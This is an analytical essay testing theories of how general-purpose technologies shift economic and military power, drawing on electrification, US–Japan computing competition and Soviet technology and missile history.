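Between 1909 and 1919 electricity's share of factory power doubled, but output per hour grew by only about 1% a year. In the following decade it grew by about 5.6% a year. Output per unit of capital was at its lowest in 1919, when electricity supplied more than half of factory power. The adoption rate rose steadily for twenty years without a matching gain in productivity. It was a misleading measure because it counted a motor attached to an old line shaft the same as a motor built into a machine, an arrangement called unit drive. The measure that mattered was the share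 of factories using unit drive, but nobody had collected that data, so Devine had to infer it from engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools. He concludes that unit drive did not become the usual form until after the war.

The First World War distorts any comparison that starts in 1919, so David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, fitted trends to labour productivity. They found growth of 1.5% a year from 1899 to 1914 and 5.1% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the decade before in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. The exception, transport equipment, had already done exceptionally well in the 1910s.

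### Why the gains took until the 1920s

David and Wright explain that tearing down a serviceable plant designed around shafts was unprofitable, so owners often added motors to the existing equipment and got only part of the benefit. Devine notes that electricity companies had much more success with firms that were building new premises.

Suppliers also had to change. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and installing them free, and its engineers worked out how best to use them. In 1909 most factories with motors still generated their own power, and purchased electricity ran only 36% of motor capacity. By 1919 it ran 57%, and its price had fallen sharply in real terms.

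David and Wright think that technology alone can't account for the surge. More than a million Europeans a year arrived in the United States before 1914. The war and then new laws stopped this, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring and tried harder to keep their workers, which suited electrified plants, where an inexperienced worker could disrupt a fast-moving line. By this account, two mostly separate developments coincided in the 1920s, so forecasting the date of the surge would have required knowing about immigration law as well as the technology.

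In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared the dynamo with the computer, which was widely used in the 1980s but had not visibly raised the productivity figures. His main advice was to judge such technologies over a long enough period, and he thought that the path from one technical system to another depends on accidents of history. The comparison is good evidence that a long delay can precede a large gain, but it can't show that any particular delay will end in one.

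### Machine tools and the American overtaking

Electricity therefore came too late to do much to help the United States catch up with Britain. At that point, motors supplied less than a tenth of the power that drove American factory machines, and most of those motors turned shafts rather than individual machines. Electricity output per head was higher in the country that led, but electricity had little to do with why the United States was already ahead.

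Electrification may have been a better guide to what came next. On Maddison's figures, the American lead over Britain in output per person grew from 8% in 1913 to about 25% in 1929. This is consistent with the country with the most electricity also being the first to reorganise its factories around it. The First World War complicates the comparison, because it damaged Britain and Germany far more than the United States.

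Ding credits the overtaking itself to machine tools, such as lathes, milling machines and grinders, which cut and shape metal. In 1963 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described how this industry spread techniques. Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars sold different products but faced the same few problems of cutting metal accurately, so a specialist toolmaker could solve a problem for a gun factory and then sell the solution to a sewing-machine company. With accurate enough tools, firms could make interchangeable parts, which workers could assemble without filing each piece to fit.

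Common standards helped American industry. In 1864 the Philadelphia toolmaker William Sellers proposed a screw thread that an ordinary mechanic could cut more easily than the British one, and American railways and the navy adopted it. This is close to Ding's idea of diffusion capacity, because the improvement was that more people could do the work. Colleges then trained mechanical engineers in roughly the same methods, which they could carry from one industry to another.

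In the 1850s British engineers toured American workshops, and the British government bought American machinery for its rifle factory at Enfield. But American manufacturing methods also spread slowly. The historian David Hounshell found that Singer, the largest maker of sewing machines, still relied on workers to fit parts by hand into the 1880s. A careful observer in 1880 could have known about these methods and seen them moving between industries, but would have had no figures comparing their spread in the United States and Germany.

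### Market size, resources and tariffs

Several other things set the United States apart, and any of them might explain why it overtook Britain.

Market size is the most plausible alternative explanation. By 1913 the United States had about 97 million people, roughly twice as many as Britain, with no tariffs between its states. A machine that makes only one part is worth buying if the factory will make that part a hundred thousand times. Size alone isn't enough, since Germany also had more people than Britain but well below its output per person. But a large market may have helped diffusion by giving firms a reason to buy the machines and hire engineers. If so, training engineers in a smaller country would have brought less benefit than Ding's theory implies.

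Natural resources also favoured the United States. By 1913 it produced more than a third of the world's coal and iron ore and over half of its copper. Gavin Wright found in 1990 that American manufactured exports relied heavily on such materials, and increasingly so between 1879 and the First World War. This suggests that American factories did well partly because metal and fuel were cheap. Wright and Paul David later argued that the abundance was itself partly an achievement, because Americans had invested in geological surveys and mining schools and found their deposits before other countries had looked for theirs. Their argument somewhat weakens the objection that resources rather than technology explain much of American success, but it isn't evidence for the role of machine tools in particular.

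Tariffs are the least convincing of the three. American tariffs were high throughout the period, but Germany raised its own in 1879 without overtaking Britain. The economist Douglas Irwin pointed out that American productivity grew fastest in services and utilities, which faced no foreign competition, and that tariffs made imported machinery more expensive.

Irwin's point leads to a more serious difficulty for Ding. In 1998 the economic historian Stephen Broadberry compared output per worker by sector and found that American manufacturing workers already produced about twice as much as British ones in 1870, and that the ratio was much the same before the First World War. The United States caught up overall because people moved out of farming, where output per worker was low, and because its services improved. On this evidence machine tools can explain why American factories were so productive,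 but they explain less well why the country as a whole overtook Britain in those decades. Ding's theory does predict gains across many sectors, and machine-made reapers, typewriters and locomotives must have helped farms, offices and railways, though it is harder to say how much.

Historians have long debated whether Britain's economy faltered in the late nineteenth century. According to *The False Start* (2025), an article on British electrification in the 1880s, recent revisions to the national accounts strengthen the impression that it did. A country can lose the lead because a rival speeds up or because its own economy slows down, and an indicator that compares new technologies is of limited use when the cause is a slowdown at home.

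### Would anyone have known which technology to watch?

Daniel Drezner objects that Ding chose iron machinery and machine tools with more than a century of hindsight. His review appears in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with a reply by Ding. Drezner finds the history persuasive, but he argues that the theory is of limited use for thinking about the present if nobody can tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. He adds that if green energy spreads more widely than AI, a country that has organized its training around AI may have built the wrong institutions.

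Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen would also like Ding to specify beforehand which kinds of training work, since otherwise he can call a country's training effective simply because the technology spread there. Ding concedes that he doesn't give precise designs. He notes that the form of training has changed from evening lectures for mechanics to degrees in computer science, but its purpose is still to widen the pool of people with the relevant skills.

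Ding replies that identifying the technologies is difficult but that researchers have made progress. His main example is a measure by Sergio Petralia, an economic geographer. Petralia collects the patents that use vocabulary associated with a technology and counts how many technical classes they fall into. If patents on trams, printing presses and ovens all mention electric motors, electricity gets a high score. The measure needs only patent texts, which are available long before the effects on productivity appear.

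This is only a partial answer, because patent measures do not always agree, even about electricity. In a 2004 paper, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined American patents from the 1920s and found that electrical inventions were broad in scope when first patented, but that later patents citing them came from a narrower range of fields than those citing other inventions. Lists of general-purpose technologies have also become very long. David and Wright mention one that includes the waterwheel, lasers and the factory system, and they worry that history may not be long enough to hold so many revolutions. If a dozen technologies score as broad at once, a government still has to choose among them. Even after the measure identifies a technology, the forecaster must work out which country will spread it best.

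In their exchange, neither Drezner nor Ding discusses the possibility that a measure could pick the right country for the wrong reason. An economist in 1890 with a perfect patent measure would probably have ranked electricity above lathes and milling machines, which by then seemed rather ordinary. The economist would have compared countries by their electricity, chosen the United States, and seen it pass Britain a decade later. This would have seemed to confirm a theory about electric motors, although motors had not yet changed how most factories worked.

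Drezner also objects that if a change of leader begins decades before anyone can see it, few politicians will have much reason to act in time. Ding points to recent American spending on technical training as evidence that governments sometimes do act in time. He adds that his job was to find out how technological revolutions affect great powers, and that applying the answer is up to policymakers. That is fair, but the delay is a problem for forecasters too. Nearly half a century passed between Gramme's dynamo and the productivity surge of the 1920s, and for most of that time the manufacturing figures would have looked the same if electricity had been a disappointment.

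## Computing: the United States and Japan

Between 1960 and the early 1990s, Japan grew much faster than the United States and took over several of the industries that Americans considered most important. Many people expected it to become the leading economy, but it stalled and never did. The case tests whether the theories can also explain why a country that seemed to have everything required failed to take the lead.

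### What observers saw in the 1980s

The Carnegie Endowment (2010) put Japan's growth between 1955 and 1990 at 6.8% a year. Jorgenson, Nomura and Samuels (2015), in *A Half Century of Trans-Pacific Competition*, estimated that Japan's total factor productivity rose from 45% of the American level in 1955 to 93% in 1991. In manufacturing, Japan had caught up by about 1980.

Japanese companies did especially well in electronics. In the early 1980s they made more than nine in ten of the world's video recorders, and American brands such as RCA sold Japanese machines under their own names. American officials worried more about memory chips (DRAM), which hold the data a computer is working on. Between 1978 and 1986, American firms' share of the world market fell from about 70% to about 20%, while Japan's rose from under 30% to about 75%. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM chip, stopped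 making DRAM in 1985. By 1990 six of the world's ten largest chip makers were Japanese.

Predictions about Japan's power followed its market shares. In 1983 the journalist David Halberstam thought Japan would be a harder rival than the Soviet Union. Henry Kissinger warned in the *Washington Post* that Japanese economic strength would eventually become military power. In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Ding, Schneider recalls both predictions and a late-1980s poll in which more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union. The Carnegie Endowment credits the Harvard sociologist Ezra Vogel with predicting in 1979 that Japan would become the leading economy, and notes that others still thought so in 1995. Vogel's book, *Japan as Number One*, was mostly about what Americans could learn from Japanese schools and companies.

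Some forecasters were more careful. According to Equitable Growth's *The United States Economy Today in the Transpacific Mirror* (2014), the usual view was that Japan had too few people to become the world's dominant economy, but that it would close the remaining 30% gap in GDP per head and that the best-paid work in research, finance and corporate management would increasingly move to Tokyo.

### The Fifth Generation project

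Japan also seemed to be ahead in planning for AI. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers, after those based on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. Most computers of the time carried out instructions one at a time. The new machines would have many processors working at once and would use logic to work out what followed from the facts and rules a user supplied. The planners hoped that people would talk to these computers in ordinary language and use them to translate documents or get expert advice.

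In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing. The American military research agency DARPA started its Strategic Computing programme the same year, and Britain launched its own research programme.

The Japanese project ended in 1992, after the government had spent about 54 billion yen, roughly $400 million at the time. Its researchers had built working parallel machines and a good deal of software, which the ministry gave away, but there was little demand for either. Ordinary workstations could by then do similar work more cheaply, and companies had lost interest in the rule-based "expert systems" that had inspired the design. The project's budget and ambition were easy to see in 1983, but they were little help in predicting who would use computers well.

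### The change of leader that never came

The Tokyo stock market peaked at the end of 1989 and had lost more than 60% of its value by August 1992. Land prices also fell. From 1991 to 2002, Japan's economy grew by only about 1% a year.

The best-known productivity figures come from the economists Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott, who calculated that Japan's total factor productivity grew 2.4% a year from 1983 to 1991 and 0.2% a year from 1991 to 2000. *The 1990s in Japan* (2000), an early draft of the same work, reported that Japan's GDP per head rose from 58% of the American level in 1970 to 86% in 1991, then fell to 74% by 1999.

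Ding adds that Japan's gap to the United States in GDP per head was wider in 2002 than in 1980. This is true in dollars but not as a percentage of the American level. Jorgenson and colleagues put Japan at 64% of that level in 1980, 79% in 1995, 70% in 2000 and 67% in 2005. American output per head grew by about half between 1980 and 2002, so a slightly smaller percentage gap was larger in dollars. Even in percentage terms, by 2005 Japan had lost about four fifths of what it gained between 1980 and 1995.

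### Solow's paradox and the American surge

For a long time it was hard to find any benefit from computers in the American figures either. The economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* in July 1987 that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He was reviewing *Manufacturing Matters*, in which Stephen Cohen and John Zysman argued that a country that lost its factories would also lose many well-paid service jobs.

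Solow's paradox arose partly because there were not yet many computers. If computers generate 1% of national income and their stock grows 20% a year, they add only 1% × 20%, or 0.2 percentage points, to growth. Jorgenson and colleagues estimate that information technology (IT) capital added 0.05 points a year to American growth in the late 1950s, 0.29 in the late 1970s and 0.51 in the early 1990s. Statisticians also struggle to measure the output of banks and hospitals, which bought many of the machines. And firms had to reorganise their work before computers made them more productive, as factories had with electric motors.

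*Sectoral Productivity and Economic Growth in Japan, 1970–98* (Fukao, Inui and colleagues, 2004) compares a breakdown of American growth with its own for Japan. American output per hour grew 1.33% a year from 1973 to 1995 and 2.07% a year from 1995 to 2000, an increase of 0.74 points. Workers having more computers and software added 0.50 points and total factor productivity added 0.36, while slower growth in other equipment and in workers' skills subtracted 0.12.

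The surge in American productivity didn't last. Total factor productivity grew 0.86% a year from 2000 to 2005, then fell slightly over the next five years, which included the financial crisis. Computers didn't give the United States a strategic advantage in the sense of permanently faster growth, but they did help it keep a higher level of productivity than Japan.

### Making computers and using them

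Ding's explanation is that Japan was about as good as the United States at making information technology but much worse at using it. Jorgenson and colleagues split each country's productivity growth by industry, which makes it possible to check this. The table shows how many percentage points two groups of industries added to annual total factor productivity growth.

| Period | IT manufacturing, Japan | IT manufacturing, US | Wholesale and retail, Japan | Wholesale and retail, US |
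|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–90 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 1990–95 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| 1995–2000 | 0.35 | 0.52 | −0.07 | 0.48 |
| 2000–05 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

From 1995 to 2005, making IT added almost as much to annual total factor productivity growth in Japan (about 0.32 percentage points) as in the United States (0.36). Shops and wholesalers, which used computers heavily, added about 0.11 points in Japan and 0.35 in the United States. This gap accounts for more than half of the difference in that growth between the two countries over the decade. In 2005, wholesale and retail trade was about two thirds as productive in Japan as in the United States.

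The difference in use is even clearer in investment. Between 1995 and 2000, IT capital added 1.02 percentage points a year to American growth and 0.37 to Japanese growth. In 1995 the United States had roughly 33 personal computers for every 100 people, and Japan had about 12.

But the timing only partly fits Ding's theory. Japanese shops and wholesalers did very well in the early 1990s, when the economy was already stalling, and fell behind only after 1995. Fukao and colleagues likewise found that productivity growth in the 1990s slowed in Japanese manufacturing and sped up in several service industries. Poor use of computers can therefore help explain why Japan missed the American surge, but not why its own growth stopped around 1991.

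Ding traces Japan's poor use of computers to training. Purdue University opened the first American computer science department in 1962, and other colleges soon followed. American universities awarded about 2,400 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1971 and about 42,000 in 1986. In the interview with Schneider, Ding contrasts this decentralised system with Japan's, which built centres of excellence at certain universities but trained too few ordinary software engineers. Japan was also less open to foreign engineers.

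Evidence from Japanese firms partly supports him. Fukao, Ikeuchi and colleagues (2016), in *Why was Japan left behind in the ICT revolution?*, found that IT specialists in Japan tended to prefer working for large firms, and that smaller firms had trouble finding efficient suppliers of IT services. Small firms therefore paid more for the same technology. They also had less cash and knew less about how to use the technology. A shortage of engineers would have this sort of effect, since the biggest employers would hire most of those available.

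The American degree figures, however, fit Ding's argument less well. The number of new graduates fell after 1986, to about 24,000 a year by the mid-1990s, just before productivity began to rise quickly. The total number of trained people was still growing, so the decline doesn't refute him, but someone watching annual degrees in 1994 would have expected the United States to do poorly.

Japan's slow start may have had other causes. Its most popular personal computers, made by NEC, could not run most American software, and early machines handled Japanese characters badly. In retail, a 1974 law let small shopkeepers delay or block the opening of large stores, and the government only began to relax it in the 1990s. In the United States, much of the gain in retail productivity came from new, efficient stores replacing old ones. The McKinsey Global Institute argued in 2001 that Walmart's management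 and the competition it created had done more for American retail than computers alone. If so, training many more programmers might not have made Japan's shops productive.

Fukao and Miyagawa (2007), in *Productivity in Japan, the US, and the Major EU Economies*, found that productivity growth slowed after 1995 in Germany, France, Britain and Italy as well as in Japan. So the United States may be the country that most needs explaining. Ding's separate statistical test of computerisation across many countries is better suited to this question than a comparison of two.

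### Was Japan too small?

David Kang, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern California, doubts that we can learn much about technology from the case. In the reviews by Drezner and colleagues, he argues that Japan was never likely to catch up because it had 130 million people to the United States' 350 million, and so would have needed three times the American GDP per head to match the American economy. Kang's American figure is too high, since the population was about 250 million in 1990. Japan therefore had about half as many people and would have needed twice the GDP per head, which was still out of reach.

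Ding replies that he studies states whose economies are both large and efficient, and that Japan was clearly one of them. In the first half of the 1990s, Japan's GDP per head peaked at around 85% of America's and its total GDP at 71%. He puts China's total GDP today at around 65% of America's.

The 71% figure is weak because it compares the two economies in current dollars. It comes from *Where Did Japan Go?* (Lawrence 2018), a blog post by a military historian, which puts Japan's economy at 32% of the American one in 1985, 71% in 1995 and 48% in 2000. Those swings are too large to be changes in real output. The yen strengthened from about 239 to the dollar in 1985 to 94 in 1995, and Jorgenson and colleagues calculate that it was then overvalued by 75%. Dividing 71% by 1.75 gives about 41%. Their own estimate for 1995, which adjusts for price differences, is 37%, and Japan was not above about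 38% in any year they list, so Kang is right about total size.

Population matters much less for output per head. The careful forecasters had already allowed for Japan's size, but they wrongly expected it to close the gap per head. In 2012 Japan's output per head was 65% of the American level, about where it had been in 1980. Its total factor productivity had dropped from 93% of the American level to 83%. Catching up normally gets harder as a country approaches the leader, which would explain slower progress but not a decline relative to the United States. This part of Ding's reply holds up, so the case can test a claim about productivity but not one about the total size of economies.

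Kang's other explanation is complacency. He points out that the number of Japanese students in the United States fell from 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023, and that Japanese governments avoided economic reform for decades. Most of this happened after growth had stopped, so it may be a result of the slowdown. Complacency more plausibly explains why Japan took so long to recover.

### The crash and weak demand

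Japan's enormous financial crash is a simpler explanation, but Hayashi and Prescott (2002) concluded that failing banks had not starved companies of money. When banks cut their lending, firms paid for investment out of their earnings and sold financial assets that they had bought with borrowed money during the boom. Even small firms, which depended on banks for outside finance, held cash and similar assets worth about 40% of their capital stock. In regions where bank lending fell faster, output and jobs did not fall much faster. Hayashi and Prescott concluded that the problem was low productivity growth, but left its cause open.

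Later history supports their view. Fukao, Ikeuchi and colleagues (2015) note in *Lessons from Japan's Secular Stagnation* that Japan had largely dealt with its bad loans by the early 2000s and that growth hardly improved. But the crash could have damaged productivity in ways that a study of lending totals would miss. Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap argued in 2008 that Japanese banks kept lending to firms that would otherwise have failed, and that these "zombies" kept better firms from growing.

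Fukao and colleagues think that Hayashi and Prescott exaggerated the slowdown in productivity growth by ignoring changes in workers' skills and treating idle factories as inefficient ones. A factory running at 80% of capacity because customers are buying less looks less productive, even though its technology is the same. Fukao and colleagues estimate that Japan's annual growth was 2.69 percentage points lower in 1991–98 than in 1983–91. Slower growth of the working-age population explains 0.79 points of this, fewer hours per person 0.72, less investment 0.51, and slower improvement in skills 0.25. Total factor productivity explains the remaining 0.43, or about 0.20 after adjusting for idle capacity. They suspect that weak demand caused much of the fall in hours and investment.

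The comparison with the United States also leaves a limited role for computers. From 1995 to 2000 the American economy grew 4.40% a year and the Japanese 1.14%, by Jorgenson and colleagues' figures. The breakdown of that 3.26-point difference is as follows:

- 1.29 points came from labour, including the growth of the American population;
- 0.96 from buildings and equipment other than IT;
- 0.65 from IT capital;
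- 0.36 from total factor productivity.

Even if slow diffusion caused all of the last two, it would explain less than a third of the difference. That is a lot for one technology, but Japan would have had a bad decade even without slow diffusion. The failure of the leading-sector theory makes the case for diffusion as the main cause look stronger than it is.

### Market share as a predictor

Market share was a poor predictor in this case. Anyone could observe it at the time, and it showed Japan ahead in chips and consumer electronics. Unlike Germany's lead in dyes before 1914, it was also the measure people in the United States were using to decide how worried to be. Output per head then moved in the United States' favor.

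The leading-sector theory may still explain why the United States kept its economic lead, if the sectors that mattered were microprocessors and personal-computer software rather than memory chips. The American firm Intel had moved from memory chips to microprocessors, and Microsoft, also American, dominated the software for personal computers. By 1993 American firms had regained the largest share of the world chip market, while Samsung of South Korea had become the largest maker of memory chips. But few of the people who warned about Japan in 1985 distinguished between these sectors, and no result could contradict the theory if its leading sector is chosen after the result is known.

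The case is much weaker evidence that diffusion measures predict well. Computers per head favoured the United States in the 1990s, but so did GDP per head, and so would the simple rule that the leader usually stays the leader. One country's failure to overtake can't show which of these is the better predictor. The American government also reacted to the forecasts. In 1986 it got Japan to agree to open its chip market to foreign suppliers, and from 1987 it helped to fund Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers. Nobody knows what would have happened to market shares without these policies, although it is hard to see how either could have produced the surge in American retailing.

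Control over inputs is a separate matter. In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), the politician Shintaro Ishihara claimed that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. Japan lost its hold on memory chips within a few years. Its companies kept a much less famous lead in the specialised chemicals that chip factories need, and in 2019 the government tightened exports of three of these materials to South Korea. Japan made most of the world's supply of some of them, and South Korean chip makers urgently had to look for other sources.

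## The Soviet Union and military technology

Japan competed with the United States mainly in industry. The Soviet Union tried to overtake the United States in both output and weapons, so its record can be used to test the same indicators against two outcomes. Soviet research spending and the number of Soviet scientists were poor guides to economic growth but fairly good guides to arms.

### The scientific manpower gap

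In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, predicted that his country would overtake the United States in output per person by about 1970, and in 1961 the Communist Party put that goal in its official programme. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2014) describes how seriously Americans took the threat. In 1959 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told Congress that the gap between the two economies would narrow dangerously by 1970 if Soviet industry kept growing at 8 or 9% a year. John F. Kennedy repeated the warning in the 1960 presidential debates.

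American officials also believed they had too few scientists. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, policymakers were preoccupied with the statistic that Soviet universities produced about twice as many science PhDs. Nicholas DeWitt, a researcher at Harvard, had estimated in 1955 that the Soviet Union trained two to three times as many scientists and engineers each year as the United States. He warned that many of the Soviet students took correspondence or evening courses and trained for very narrow jobs. The historian David Kaiser later showed that politicians and journalists mostly repeated DeWitt's totals without the warnings.

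By 1970 the Soviet Union also led in research spending, at 3.28% of national product against 2.57% in the United States. Anyone ranking countries by innovation capacity would therefore have expected the Soviet Union to keep rising. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) compares this mistake with current assessments of China. Ding uses "diffusion deficit" to describe a state that is much better at inventing than at spreading its inventions.

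### Fast growth, slow productivity

Growth figures would have supported the same forecast. The table uses Angus Maddison's estimates for 1950 to 1973, which Trachtenberg reproduces.

| Country | Annual growth in output | Annual growth in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 5.05% | 0.50% |
| United States | 3.66% | 1.49% |
| France | 5.13% | 3.69% |
| West Germany | 5.92% | 4.14% |
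| Japan | 9.29% | 5.47% |

The Soviet economy grew faster than the American one mainly because it added workers and machines faster. Abram Bergson, a Harvard economist and the leading Western specialist on the Soviet economy, explained why this could not continue. If a country invests a constant share of its output, its stock of machines and buildings ends up growing at the same rate as output. Call that rate g. The usual growth formula then becomes

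g = growth in total factor productivity + α × g + (1 − α) × growth in labour

and rearranging it gives

g = growth in labour + growth in total factor productivity ÷ (1 − α)

In 1970 Congress received a projection that the Soviet working-age population would grow by about 1% a year until 1990. Three years earlier the CIA had estimated that Soviet total factor productivity grew 2.8% a year in the late 1950s and 0.6% a year in the early 1960s. If capital's share of output (α) is a third, the late-1950s rate implies long-run economic growth of 5.2% a year and the early-1960s rate implies only 1.9%. The CIA later estimated that the economy grew 1.8% a year from 1981 to 1985. The close match is partly luck, because by then productivity had stopped growing and heavy investment was making up some of the difference. Still, the figures needed for a pessimistic forecast were available by 1970.

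The usual rival explanation, military spending, does not fit the timing of the slowdown, and weapons count as output too, although the CIA itself blamed military spending in January 1964. By the agency's estimates, defence took about 13% of national product in the mid-1950s, when growth was fast, and about 9% in the 1960s, when it slowed, while investment's share rose. Some scholars think the true military share was much higher, though Trachtenberg notes that the main document behind a figure of about 24% was probably a forgery. Budget shares also miss one plausible harm of the arms programme, that weapons plants took the best engineers and materials.

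### Steel and computers

Steel is an example of the diffusion problem in a single process. In continuous casting, a steelworks pours molten metal straight into a long slab instead of making separate ingots and reheating them, which saves fuel and reduces scrap. Soviet engineers were among the first to use it, in the 1950s, but in 1980 Soviet works made only 10.7% of their steel this way, against 59% in Japan, which had started later. Judging countries by one technology can still be misleading. The American share was only about 20%, so continuous casting would have correctly ranked the United States above the Soviet Union, but it would have ranked Japan far above both, and Japan lost ground to the United States in the 1990s.

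The Soviet Union had built working computers by the early 1950s, as Goodman notes in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, but by the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming. According to a 1967 report quoted in the CIA's *Development of Economic Intelligence* (1974), an in-house history of the agency's economic research, Soviet managers had fewer than 500 computers for processing economic data, all outdated, and perhaps three million people did the paperwork mostly by hand. The United States used more than 15,000 computers for the same kind of work. The CIA thought Soviet computer technology was only about five years behind, so the gap in use was far wider than the gap in design. Soviet planners had concentrated their computers on military and scientific work.

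Soviet managers had good reasons to avoid new methods, because the plan rewarded them for quantity and a factory that stopped to install new equipment could miss its target. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984) describes the resistance this created, and reports that a Soviet factory generally took two to seven years to go from first interest in a piece of Western technology to operating it. The economist Joseph Berliner wrote in 1973 that technical knowledge crosses borders through publications, products and people, and that people carry it best. The Soviet Union relied mostly on publications and hardly at all on people. Soviet leaders knew they had a problem, and *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of Soviet technology policy, lists five experiments in managing innovation, including research and development corporations that combined every stage in one organization.

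### The CIA's 1969 forecast

In June 1969 the CIA's economists completed *The Technological Gap: The USSR vs the US and Western Europe*, classified Secret, according to the CIA's *Transmittal of OER Reports*. They compared the average level of technology in use in each branch of Soviet industry with the level in the West. No major branch matched either the United States or Western Europe. They estimated that the Soviet Union got about a third as much output as the United States from the same capital and labour, and a little over three fifths as much as Western Europe. Even these estimates did not account for the poorer quality and narrower range of Soviet goods. The gap apparently narrowed somewhat in the 1950s, but it was growing again in the 1960s.

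The economists mainly blamed central planning for the gap. They thought the West had a better educated workforce and spent more on research, but that these differences were too small to explain it. The state was the only entrepreneur, and universities trained narrow specialists. They expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind in the average level of technology in use while technology was changing fast, and possibly even in advanced weapons and space.

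The CIA's forecast is a rare case of using a measure of diffusion to predict a specific outcome in advance. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind the West, which didn't simply follow from its being poorer, since poorer countries can often grow faster by copying, as Japan was doing. By the agency's later estimates, Soviet output fell from 58% of the American level in 1975 to 55% in 1983.

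The forecast is less impressive as evidence for diffusion measures for two reasons. First, the economists believed that the West also led in research spending, so they did not think they were choosing between rival indicators. Ding's comparison instead depends on research as a share of national product, where the Soviet Union led. Second, much of the bad news was already public. Trachtenberg shows that American newspapers had reported the Soviet slowdown since January 1964, and that by the late 1960s most Western specialists thought it had deep causes. The Berkeley economist Gregory Grossman had argued in 1962 that central command clashed with the needs of a modern economy. The CIA's industry comparisons added a reason to expect the trend to continue, but someone who knew only the productivity figures could have reached nearly the same conclusion.

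### Missiles and parity

The CIA's doubts about weapons were premature. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and its first thermonuclear device in 1953. In August 1957 it tested the first intercontinental missile, the type of rocket that put Sputnik into orbit. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* on Soviet trends from 1958 to 1963 concluded that Soviet leaders thought power was shifting towards them, probably mainly because of such advances.

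The Soviet Union built the first intercontinental missile, but the rocket needed hours of preparation and enormous launch sites, so the country deployed only a handful. By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had about 180 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union a few dozen at most. Soviet factories then produced simpler designs in large numbers, and the Soviet Union passed the United States around 1970. A 1972 agreement froze land-based launchers at about 1,600 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States. The United States still had more warheads because it had begun putting several on each missile, but each country could destroy the other after absorbing an attack.

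The planning system that failed in steel and data processing worked much better in military technology. The CIA economist Rush Greenslade pointed out in 1970 that Soviet military customers supervised the design and production of their orders, while civilian users had no such contact with producers. Missile programmes could also take the best people and materials from the rest of the economy. Their task was smaller too, because parity required well under two thousand launchers and the crews to run them, whereas raising productivity would have required changes in tens of thousands of factories whose managers had little to gain from them.

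### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the bomb, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build one. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

Groves relied partly on control of inputs. In 1944 the United States and Britain had set up a trust to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore, and he doubted the Soviet Union had much of its own. But Soviet geologists found enough in occupied Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. The physicist Klaus Fuchs also passed on the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, which the first Soviet bomb copied. Most historians think espionage saved the Soviet Union only a year or two. The underlying physics was public, and Hiroshima had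 shown that a bomb would work.

The American atomic monopoly also provided less military capability than it appeared to. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that in mid-1948 the United States had about 50 bombs and only about 30 aircraft that could carry them, and that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one bomb.

Most historians think that the American atomic monopoly brought little lasting leverage. In September 1945 US Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London hoping that the bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with, but they conceded almost nothing. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but those planes could not carry atomic bombs. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the monopoly probably made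 Stalin more cautious about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he didn't want to seem intimidated.

NATO is the best evidence that being first to the bomb gave the United States a lasting advantage. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and its bomb helped to reassure West European governments that faced a larger Soviet army. They formed the alliance with the United States in April 1949, four months before the Soviet test, and it outlasted the monopoly by decades. But the alliance also relied on American money and troops, so it is hard to say how much it owed to the United States having the bomb first. Some American officers wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb, but Truman refused. Without such an attack, the United States had no obvious way to turn its four-year monopoly into a permanent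 lead.

### Adoption inside armed forces

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a general theory of who benefits from new weapons, called adoption-capacity theory. In this theory, the financial difficulty of adopting a weapon depends on how much the equipment costs and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational difficulty depends on how far an armed force must change its training, careers and idea of its own job. Such change is hardest for old organisations that define their mission narrowly and rarely experiment.

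When an innovation is expensive but needs little reorganisation, other rich states soon copy it and the balance of power changes little. When it is cheap but needs major reorganisation, newer and more flexible forces gain on established ones. When it is expensive and needs major reorganisation, few states can adopt it, and those that do may stay ahead for a long time.

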